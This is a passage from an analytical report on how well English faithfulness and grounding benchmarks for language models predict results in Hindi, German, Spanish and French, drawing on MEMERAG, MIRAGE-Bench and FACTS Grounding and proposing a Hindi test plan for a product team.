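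One of the researchers read the models' answers to 100 questions and found that they usually handled common mixtures of Hindi and English but did badly with rarer words. When asked in how many days a patient could "take Karwat" (turn over in bed), one model replied that the patient could start cooking after a week. Misspellings also caused errors. When a patient asking about shaving typed "saving", a model advised against saving after surgery.

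These answers fail on relevance, but some answers to another question were unfaithful. A patient asked about a heart medicine that the hospital's documents didn't mention, and the approved reply was that the chatbot didn't know. About half of the models declined to answer, but some replied that the patient could take it. The question was in English, so high English scores wouldn't rule out this kind of mistake.

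### Developers' scores by language

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, part of its documentation for developers, compares its 2026 Claude models across 15 languages on the translated exam Global-MMLU. Each figure is a percentage of the same model's English score:

| Language | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.0 | 98.1 |
| French | 99.6 | 99.3 | 98.7 | 97.7 |
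| German | 99.5 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 97.4 |
| Hindi | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 | 96.6 |
| Yoruba | 98.5 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 87.0 |

The three larger models score almost the same in Hindi as in German, and Haiku, the smallest, scores less than a point lower in Hindi. The smaller models score clearly lower in Yoruba, a Nigerian language with far less text online.

Reporting scores as percentages of the English score can make a gap look smaller than it would feel to users. If Haiku answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, its Hindi score, at 96.6% of that, would be about 87%. Its share of wrong answers would rise from 10% to 13%, an increase of almost a third. The differences for Fable are too small to interpret, because Anthropic left out up to 1.7% of the questions for any score when a safety filter blocked them or the model didn't answer. Anthropic also ran the models at their highest reasoning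 effort, which many products don't use because it is slower and costs more.

The exam supplies no passages, so these scores don't measure faithfulness. They are probably also a poor guide to how models handle Hindi in Latin letters. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script for the best results, but a company can't ensure this when its customers type in Latin letters, as the cataract patients did.

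Independent testers also use this exam. Artificial Analysis' *Sprache*, a page of Hindi results from the shorter Global-MMLU-Lite, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 94 points, Claude Opus 4.6 92 and GPT-5 91. GPT-5's high score did not carry over to finding the day's news in Hindi. In the February news test, it was right 85% of the time across all six languages, and less often in Hindi.

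## What an English benchmark score predicts for other languages

An English grounding score helps rule out weak models, because models that rank low in English usually rank low in Hindi, German, Spanish and French too. It is a poor predictor of how faithful a model will be in those languages or what mistakes it will make, and it isn't enough to choose between several good models.

### The level of faithfulness

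In MEMERAG, a model's faithfulness score in another language differed from its English score by 11 percentage points on average, across the 20 combinations of five models and four other languages. Chance alone would produce differences of about 5 or 6 points at MEMERAG's sample sizes. The other language scored higher than English in 11 of the 20 combinations, so the English score isn't an upper limit.

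Even within English, a score on one task can be a poor guide to performance on another. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had six models from 2023 answer everyday questions, summarise news and write overviews of restaurants and bars from structured data. Two people marked the unsupported words in each response. GPT-4 had at least one unsupported detail in 5% of its answers to questions, 8% of its summaries and 28% of its business overviews. A benchmark score may therefore be wrong even for a product's English users if the product does a different task.

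### Which model is best

A team choosing a model may care less about the exact level than about the order. Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. For n models, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The next table ranks the five MEMERAG models by their share of supported sentences. The ranks and correlations are this report's own calculations from the percentages that Cruz Blandón and colleagues published.

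| Model | English | Spanish | Hindi | German | French |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLM-E | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| LLM-B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| LLM-D | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| LLM-C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| LLM-A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Correlation with English | | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.6 |

For Hindi, the rank differences are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 14, so the correlation is 1 − 84/120, or 0.3.

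LLM-E scored highest in English (77.2%), but in Hindi it scored 73.3%, well below LLM-B's 84.9%. Across the four other languages, LLM-E averaged 69.0%, slightly less than the average of all five models (70.3%). Choosing the top English model would therefore have worked no better in those languages than choosing at random. LLM-B was only 1.1 points behind in English and averaged 80.0% in the other languages.

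These correlations are very sensitive to small score differences. In Hindi, LLM-E and LLM-A are 0.1 points apart, and swapping their ranks changes the correlation from 0.3 to −0.1. In German, swapping the ranks of two models that are 0.4 points apart raises it from 0.1 to 0.5. Four of the five French scores lie within 1.2 points of each other, and treating those four as tied changes the correlation from −0.6 to about −0.35.

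With five models, only a perfect match with the English order or a perfect reversal of it would be significant at the 5% level. About one in 15 random orders would agree with the English order at least as well as the Spanish order does. The models also answered different questions. We therefore can't determine from MEMERAG whether the best model really changes with the language, but its results do show that a small lead in English is a weak reason to choose a model for Hindi.

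### How MIRAGE-Bench ranks models

The larger study of rankings, *MIRAGE-BENCH* (Thakur, Kazi and colleagues, 2024), covers 19 models in 18 languages. It took its questions from MIRACL, a collection of native questions that MEMERAG also uses. Models received each question with about ten passages, some relevant and some not, and had to cite passages in their answers. The study used 787 English questions and 350 Hindi ones.

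Comparing every pair of models on every question would have cost too much. Nineteen models make 171 pairs, and having GPT-4o judge them all costs $5 to $10 per question. Thakur and colleagues therefore trained a cheap substitute for the judge:

1. They measured features of every answer, such as whether it cited the relevant passages, whether those passages supported its sentences, how much it overlapped with GPT-4's answer, and how fluent it was. Small models and simple formulas did the measuring.
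2. On 100 questions per language, GPT-4o compared all the pairs and chose the better answer.
3. A Bradley–Terry model turned these wins and losses into a strength score for each model. It assumes that model i beats model j with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)), where θ is a model's strength. A lead of 1 in strength means winning about 73% of the time.
4. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learned to predict the strengths from the features. The researchers then used it to rank the models on all the questions.

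The substitute's rankings agree closely with GPT-4o's. On average, the two rankings order about 95% of pairs the same way, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.909 (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order). Tau is higher in Hindi (0.946) than in English (0.835).

Most of that agreement comes from models whose GPT-4o results the forest was trained on. When Thakur and colleagues held back four models at random in seven languages, the forest explained 83% of the variation in their strengths in Telugu, 41% to 50% in four other languages, and almost none in Japanese and Russian. The seven did not include English, Hindi, German, Spanish or French. The method is a cheap way to extend a ranking to more questions, but it isn't reliable for ranking a new model.

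### How stable the rankings are

The GPT-4o rankings avoid this problem because they don't use the substitute. Here are the Spearman correlations between the English ranking and the other four, calculated from the published ranks:

| Models included | German | Spanish | French | Hindi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 19 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| All except the top four | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.53 |

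GPT-4o, GPT-4, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B take the first four places in all five languages. GPT-4o comes first or second in all 18 rankings. Including such strong models alongside very small ones raises the correlations, because almost any test would separate them. Among the other 15 models, the English order predicts the Hindi order much less well.

Most of the disagreement between the English and Hindi results comes from Phi-3 Small, a 7-billion-parameter Microsoft model that ranks 6th in English and last in Hindi. Without it, the correlation rises from 0.77 to 0.92 across the remaining 18 models. Phi-3 Small ranks between 6th and 10th in English, German, Spanish and French, but 14th or lower in the other 14 languages, which no English test would have revealed. It probably saw too little text in those languages during training.

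The English ranking is still a good way to decide which models to drop before testing the rest in Hindi. All of the top ten models in English except Phi-3 Small are also in the top ten in Hindi. Of the nine models outside the English top ten, only Llama 3 8B makes the top ten in Hindi, and it comes tenth.

These rankings reflect the overall quality of an answer more than its faithfulness. Fluency and overlap with GPT-4's answer were among the features that best predicted GPT-4o's preferences. When Thakur and colleagues removed the features for support and for the language of the answer, the forest's agreement with GPT-4o stayed the same or rose slightly in all seven languages they tried. Faithfulness rankings could therefore change more between languages than these do. Thakur and colleagues also warn that GPT-4o may favour models from its own developer, OpenAI, which would help keep GPT-4o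 and GPT-4 at the top in every language.

The detector results from Thoresen and Smart deal more directly with faithfulness, and they also suggest that English results are a reasonable way to screen models for use in other languages. Cogito 32B had the smallest share of flagged answers in English, and its share was within two points of the best model's in German, Danish and Icelandic. The smallest model did worst in all four languages. But the five models differ greatly in size, which makes their ranking more likely to hold across languages.

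### The kinds of error

In MEMERAG, the mix of errors in English poorly predicted the mix in Hindi. Wrong reasoning and shifted nuances made up 53% of the unsupported sentences in English but only 8% in Hindi, while added information made up 22% in English and 58% in Hindi. Applying the English mix to Hindi's overall error rate would predict added information in 5.7% of Hindi sentences, but annotators found it in 14.8%.

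Annotators often disagreed about these detailed labels, particularly in Hindi, so the true difference may be smaller. The mix of error types in English also depends on the dataset. Niu and colleagues found that responses in RAGTruth added baseless information far more often than they contradicted the source, especially when answering questions. That pattern looks more like MEMERAG's Hindi results than its English ones.

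Some of this difference comes from how the datasets label errors. RAGTruth has no category for wrong reasoning and counts unsupported inferences as a subtle kind of baseless information, so the same mistake could get different labels in the two datasets. Still, a team that tunes its prompts on English errors could easily focus on faulty inferences while its Hindi users mostly get invented details.

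### The main English benchmarks

Three benchmarks supply much of the English evidence on grounding:

| Benchmark | Material | Who judges | What the score counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FACTS Grounding | 1,719 requests, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens | Two LLM judges | Responses that are fully grounded and meet the request |
| RAGTruth | 17,790 responses by six models | Two people per response | Responses and words that lack support |
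| Vectara's leaderboard | More than 7,700 articles to summarise | The company's own detector | Summaries that the detector rejects |

*The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's FACTS Grounding benchmark, which uses requests that people wrote about documents in areas such as finance, medicine and law. A response fails if it contains even one unsupported claim. It also fails if it is evasive, even if it is fully grounded. For example, if a user asks why a company's revenue fell, replying that the company "faced challenges" isn't enough.

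In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) kept the same requests for the second version but replaced the judges. They tested the new judges on 320 human-labelled responses. The published figures imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 83% of the grounded responses and rejected 49% of the ungrounded ones, while GPT-5 accepted 73% and rejected 68%. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a judge in the first version, rejected only 15% of the ungrounded responses with the original prompt.

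Given the new judges' error rates, a model that was always faithful would score only about 78%. The highest score in December 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%, which doesn't mean that a quarter of its responses lacked support. However, the error rates probably vary from model to model. At these rates, a model whose responses were never fully grounded would score about 42%, yet o3 scored 36.2%, although its score may have been lowered because evasive responses were failed. FACTS scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often they are faithful.

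Vectara, which sells software for retrieval-augmented generation, keeps the articles that models summarize for its hallucination leaderboard private so that developers can't train on them. Its detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. In *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*, Awadallah and Mendelevitch describe a recent expansion from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700, with longer and more complex texts. The leaderboard covers only summaries, so it doesn't test whether a model answers a question.

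None of the three seems to have an official multilingual version. The two FACTS papers don't mention one, and RAGTruth uses English sources and annotators chosen for their English. SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard*, which describes an earlier version of Vectara's ranking, lists the restriction to English among its limitations. Vectara's detector does work in other languages. The company's undated announcement, *HHEM*, lists eight, including German, French and Spanish but not Hindi.

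### What a translation loses

Other researchers have translated RAGTruth into several European languages and Turkish. For *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 27B translated the dataset into Turkish, and translation took about 12 hours per language on one GPU. Translation is therefore cheaper than paying people to label thousands of new responses.

The Turkish answers are translations of what six models wrote in English in 2023, so they contain the mistakes those models made in English. Researchers can use them to train or test a Turkish detector, but not to measure how faithful a model is when it writes in Turkish. For that, they would have to translate the sources and questions, have models write new answers in Turkish, and check those answers.

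FACTS Grounding would suit this approach better than RAGTruth because it doesn't require labelled answers. Its judges assess each new response using only the request and the document. A team could translate some of the 860 public examples into Hindi and run any model on them, but it would first have to check the judges' ratings against those of Hindi speakers.

Translation can also make labels wrong. If an English passage uses "usually" and the answer uses "often", an annotator may mark a shift in nuance. A Hindi translator could reasonably use *aksar* for both words, and the translated answer would then be labeled with an error it no longer contains. Labels on individual words are even harder to transfer, because Hindi and Turkish order words differently from English.

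Poor translation can keep a language out of a translated benchmark. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* machine-translated FRANK, an English dataset with faithfulness labels, into German, Spanish, French, Arabic and Italian. It left out Hindi after a reading of the translations showed they were too poor.

Thoresen and Smart avoided translation by inserting errors into answers from each language's own Wikipedia, which gave them training data in 215 languages.

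The best way to find out how much translation matters would be to run the same models on native and translated questions about the same documents. LLM judges did better in Hindi than in English on MEMERAG's native sentences but worse in Hindi on a translated exam, which hints that translation matters. However, the two tests also differ in task, so translation may not be the reason.

### When English results are enough

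The main reasons to rely on English benchmarks are cost and precision. FACTS scores typically have a margin of error of about 2 points, compared with around 10 for a single model's score in one MEMERAG language. Two annotators labeled every RAGTruth response, while most MEMERAG answers had one. The criteria that judges learn from English labels also transfer fairly well to other languages. English benchmarks are the right place to start for a team with twenty candidate models and little money.

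English scores are less useful for the final choice. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.9%, 69.6% and 69.0% on FACTS Grounding, too close to separate them even in English. Differences between languages could easily outweigh gaps that small. The top models also change quickly, and the multilingual rankings cover models from 2024. Newer models may differ less between languages, which is a reason to expect a good result in Hindi but doesn't show that they achieve one.

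English benchmarks also can't detect some failures, including replies in the wrong language. Thakur and colleagues found that small models such as Gemma 1.1 2B often replied in English to questions in other languages. A user who reads only Hindi couldn't use such an answer, however faithful it was.

### A test for a team adding Hindi

A team with a working English product could use English benchmarks to choose two or three models as finalists, then run the test below. The numbers assume two finalists.

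A Hindi test set could contain 300 native questions, collected from Hindi-speaking users or from Hindi speakers who know the product. It would keep Latin-script and mixed Hindi–English questions in the proportions in which users write them. Saving the passages the search returns would let both models answer from the same text. About 50 of the questions would be paired with passages that don't contain the answer. MEMERAG left such cases out, but they are common in real use and show whether a model responds that it can't answer.

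A parallel test needs another 300 questions, with their passages, in both Hindi and English. Half should start in Hindi and half in English, with professional translators producing the other version, so that both languages include translated text. The model that did better on the native questions should then answer both versions with the same instructions.

Native speakers should label the native answers without knowing which model wrote them, and a second person should also label one answer in five. Bilingual annotators should each label parallel answers in both languages, so that they judge Hindi and English equally strictly.

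This comes to 600 native answers, 120 repeat labels and 600 parallel answers. At MEMERAG's pace of five and a half minutes each, labelling would take about 120 hours. 300 questions would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 7 points between two models, or between two languages for one model, if around 70% of sentences are supported and the two scores on each question have a correlation of 0.5. With no correlation, the smallest detectable difference is closer to 10 points.

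**Separate scores.** Faithfulness and relevance need their own scores because they call for different repairs. Suppose one model gives unsupported answers 20% of the time and irrelevant ones 5% of the time, while another does the reverse. If the failures don't overlap, both models get 75% on a combined score like the one in FACTS. The first model needs stricter grounding, and the second needs help with understanding the question. The team should report:

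- the share of sentences that the passages support
- the share of answers with an invented or contradicted fact
- the share of answers that address the question
- how often the model says that the answer is missing when it is there, and how often it answers when nothing in the passages does

The second figure avoids the finer error types that annotators rarely agree on. The last two prevent a model from looking good only because it declines difficult questions.

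Together, the native and parallel results suggest what to do next:

| Native Hindi result | Gap on parallel questions | Likely reason | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good | Small | The model handles Hindi well | Launch, and keep checking samples |
| Poor | Large | The model has trouble with Hindi text | Try the other finalist, or translate the passages into English |
| Poor | Small | The questions are harder or the passages are worse | Improve the search and the Hindi documents |
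| Good | Large | Current questions are easy enough to hide the weakness | Launch for those uses, and retest before adding harder ones |

The team should decide what counts as "good" before it sees the results, based on how much harm a wrong answer could do. A hospital chatbot needs a much lower rate of invented facts than a film guide. After launch, the team can also use the labelled answers to correct an LLM judge's scores in Hindi.
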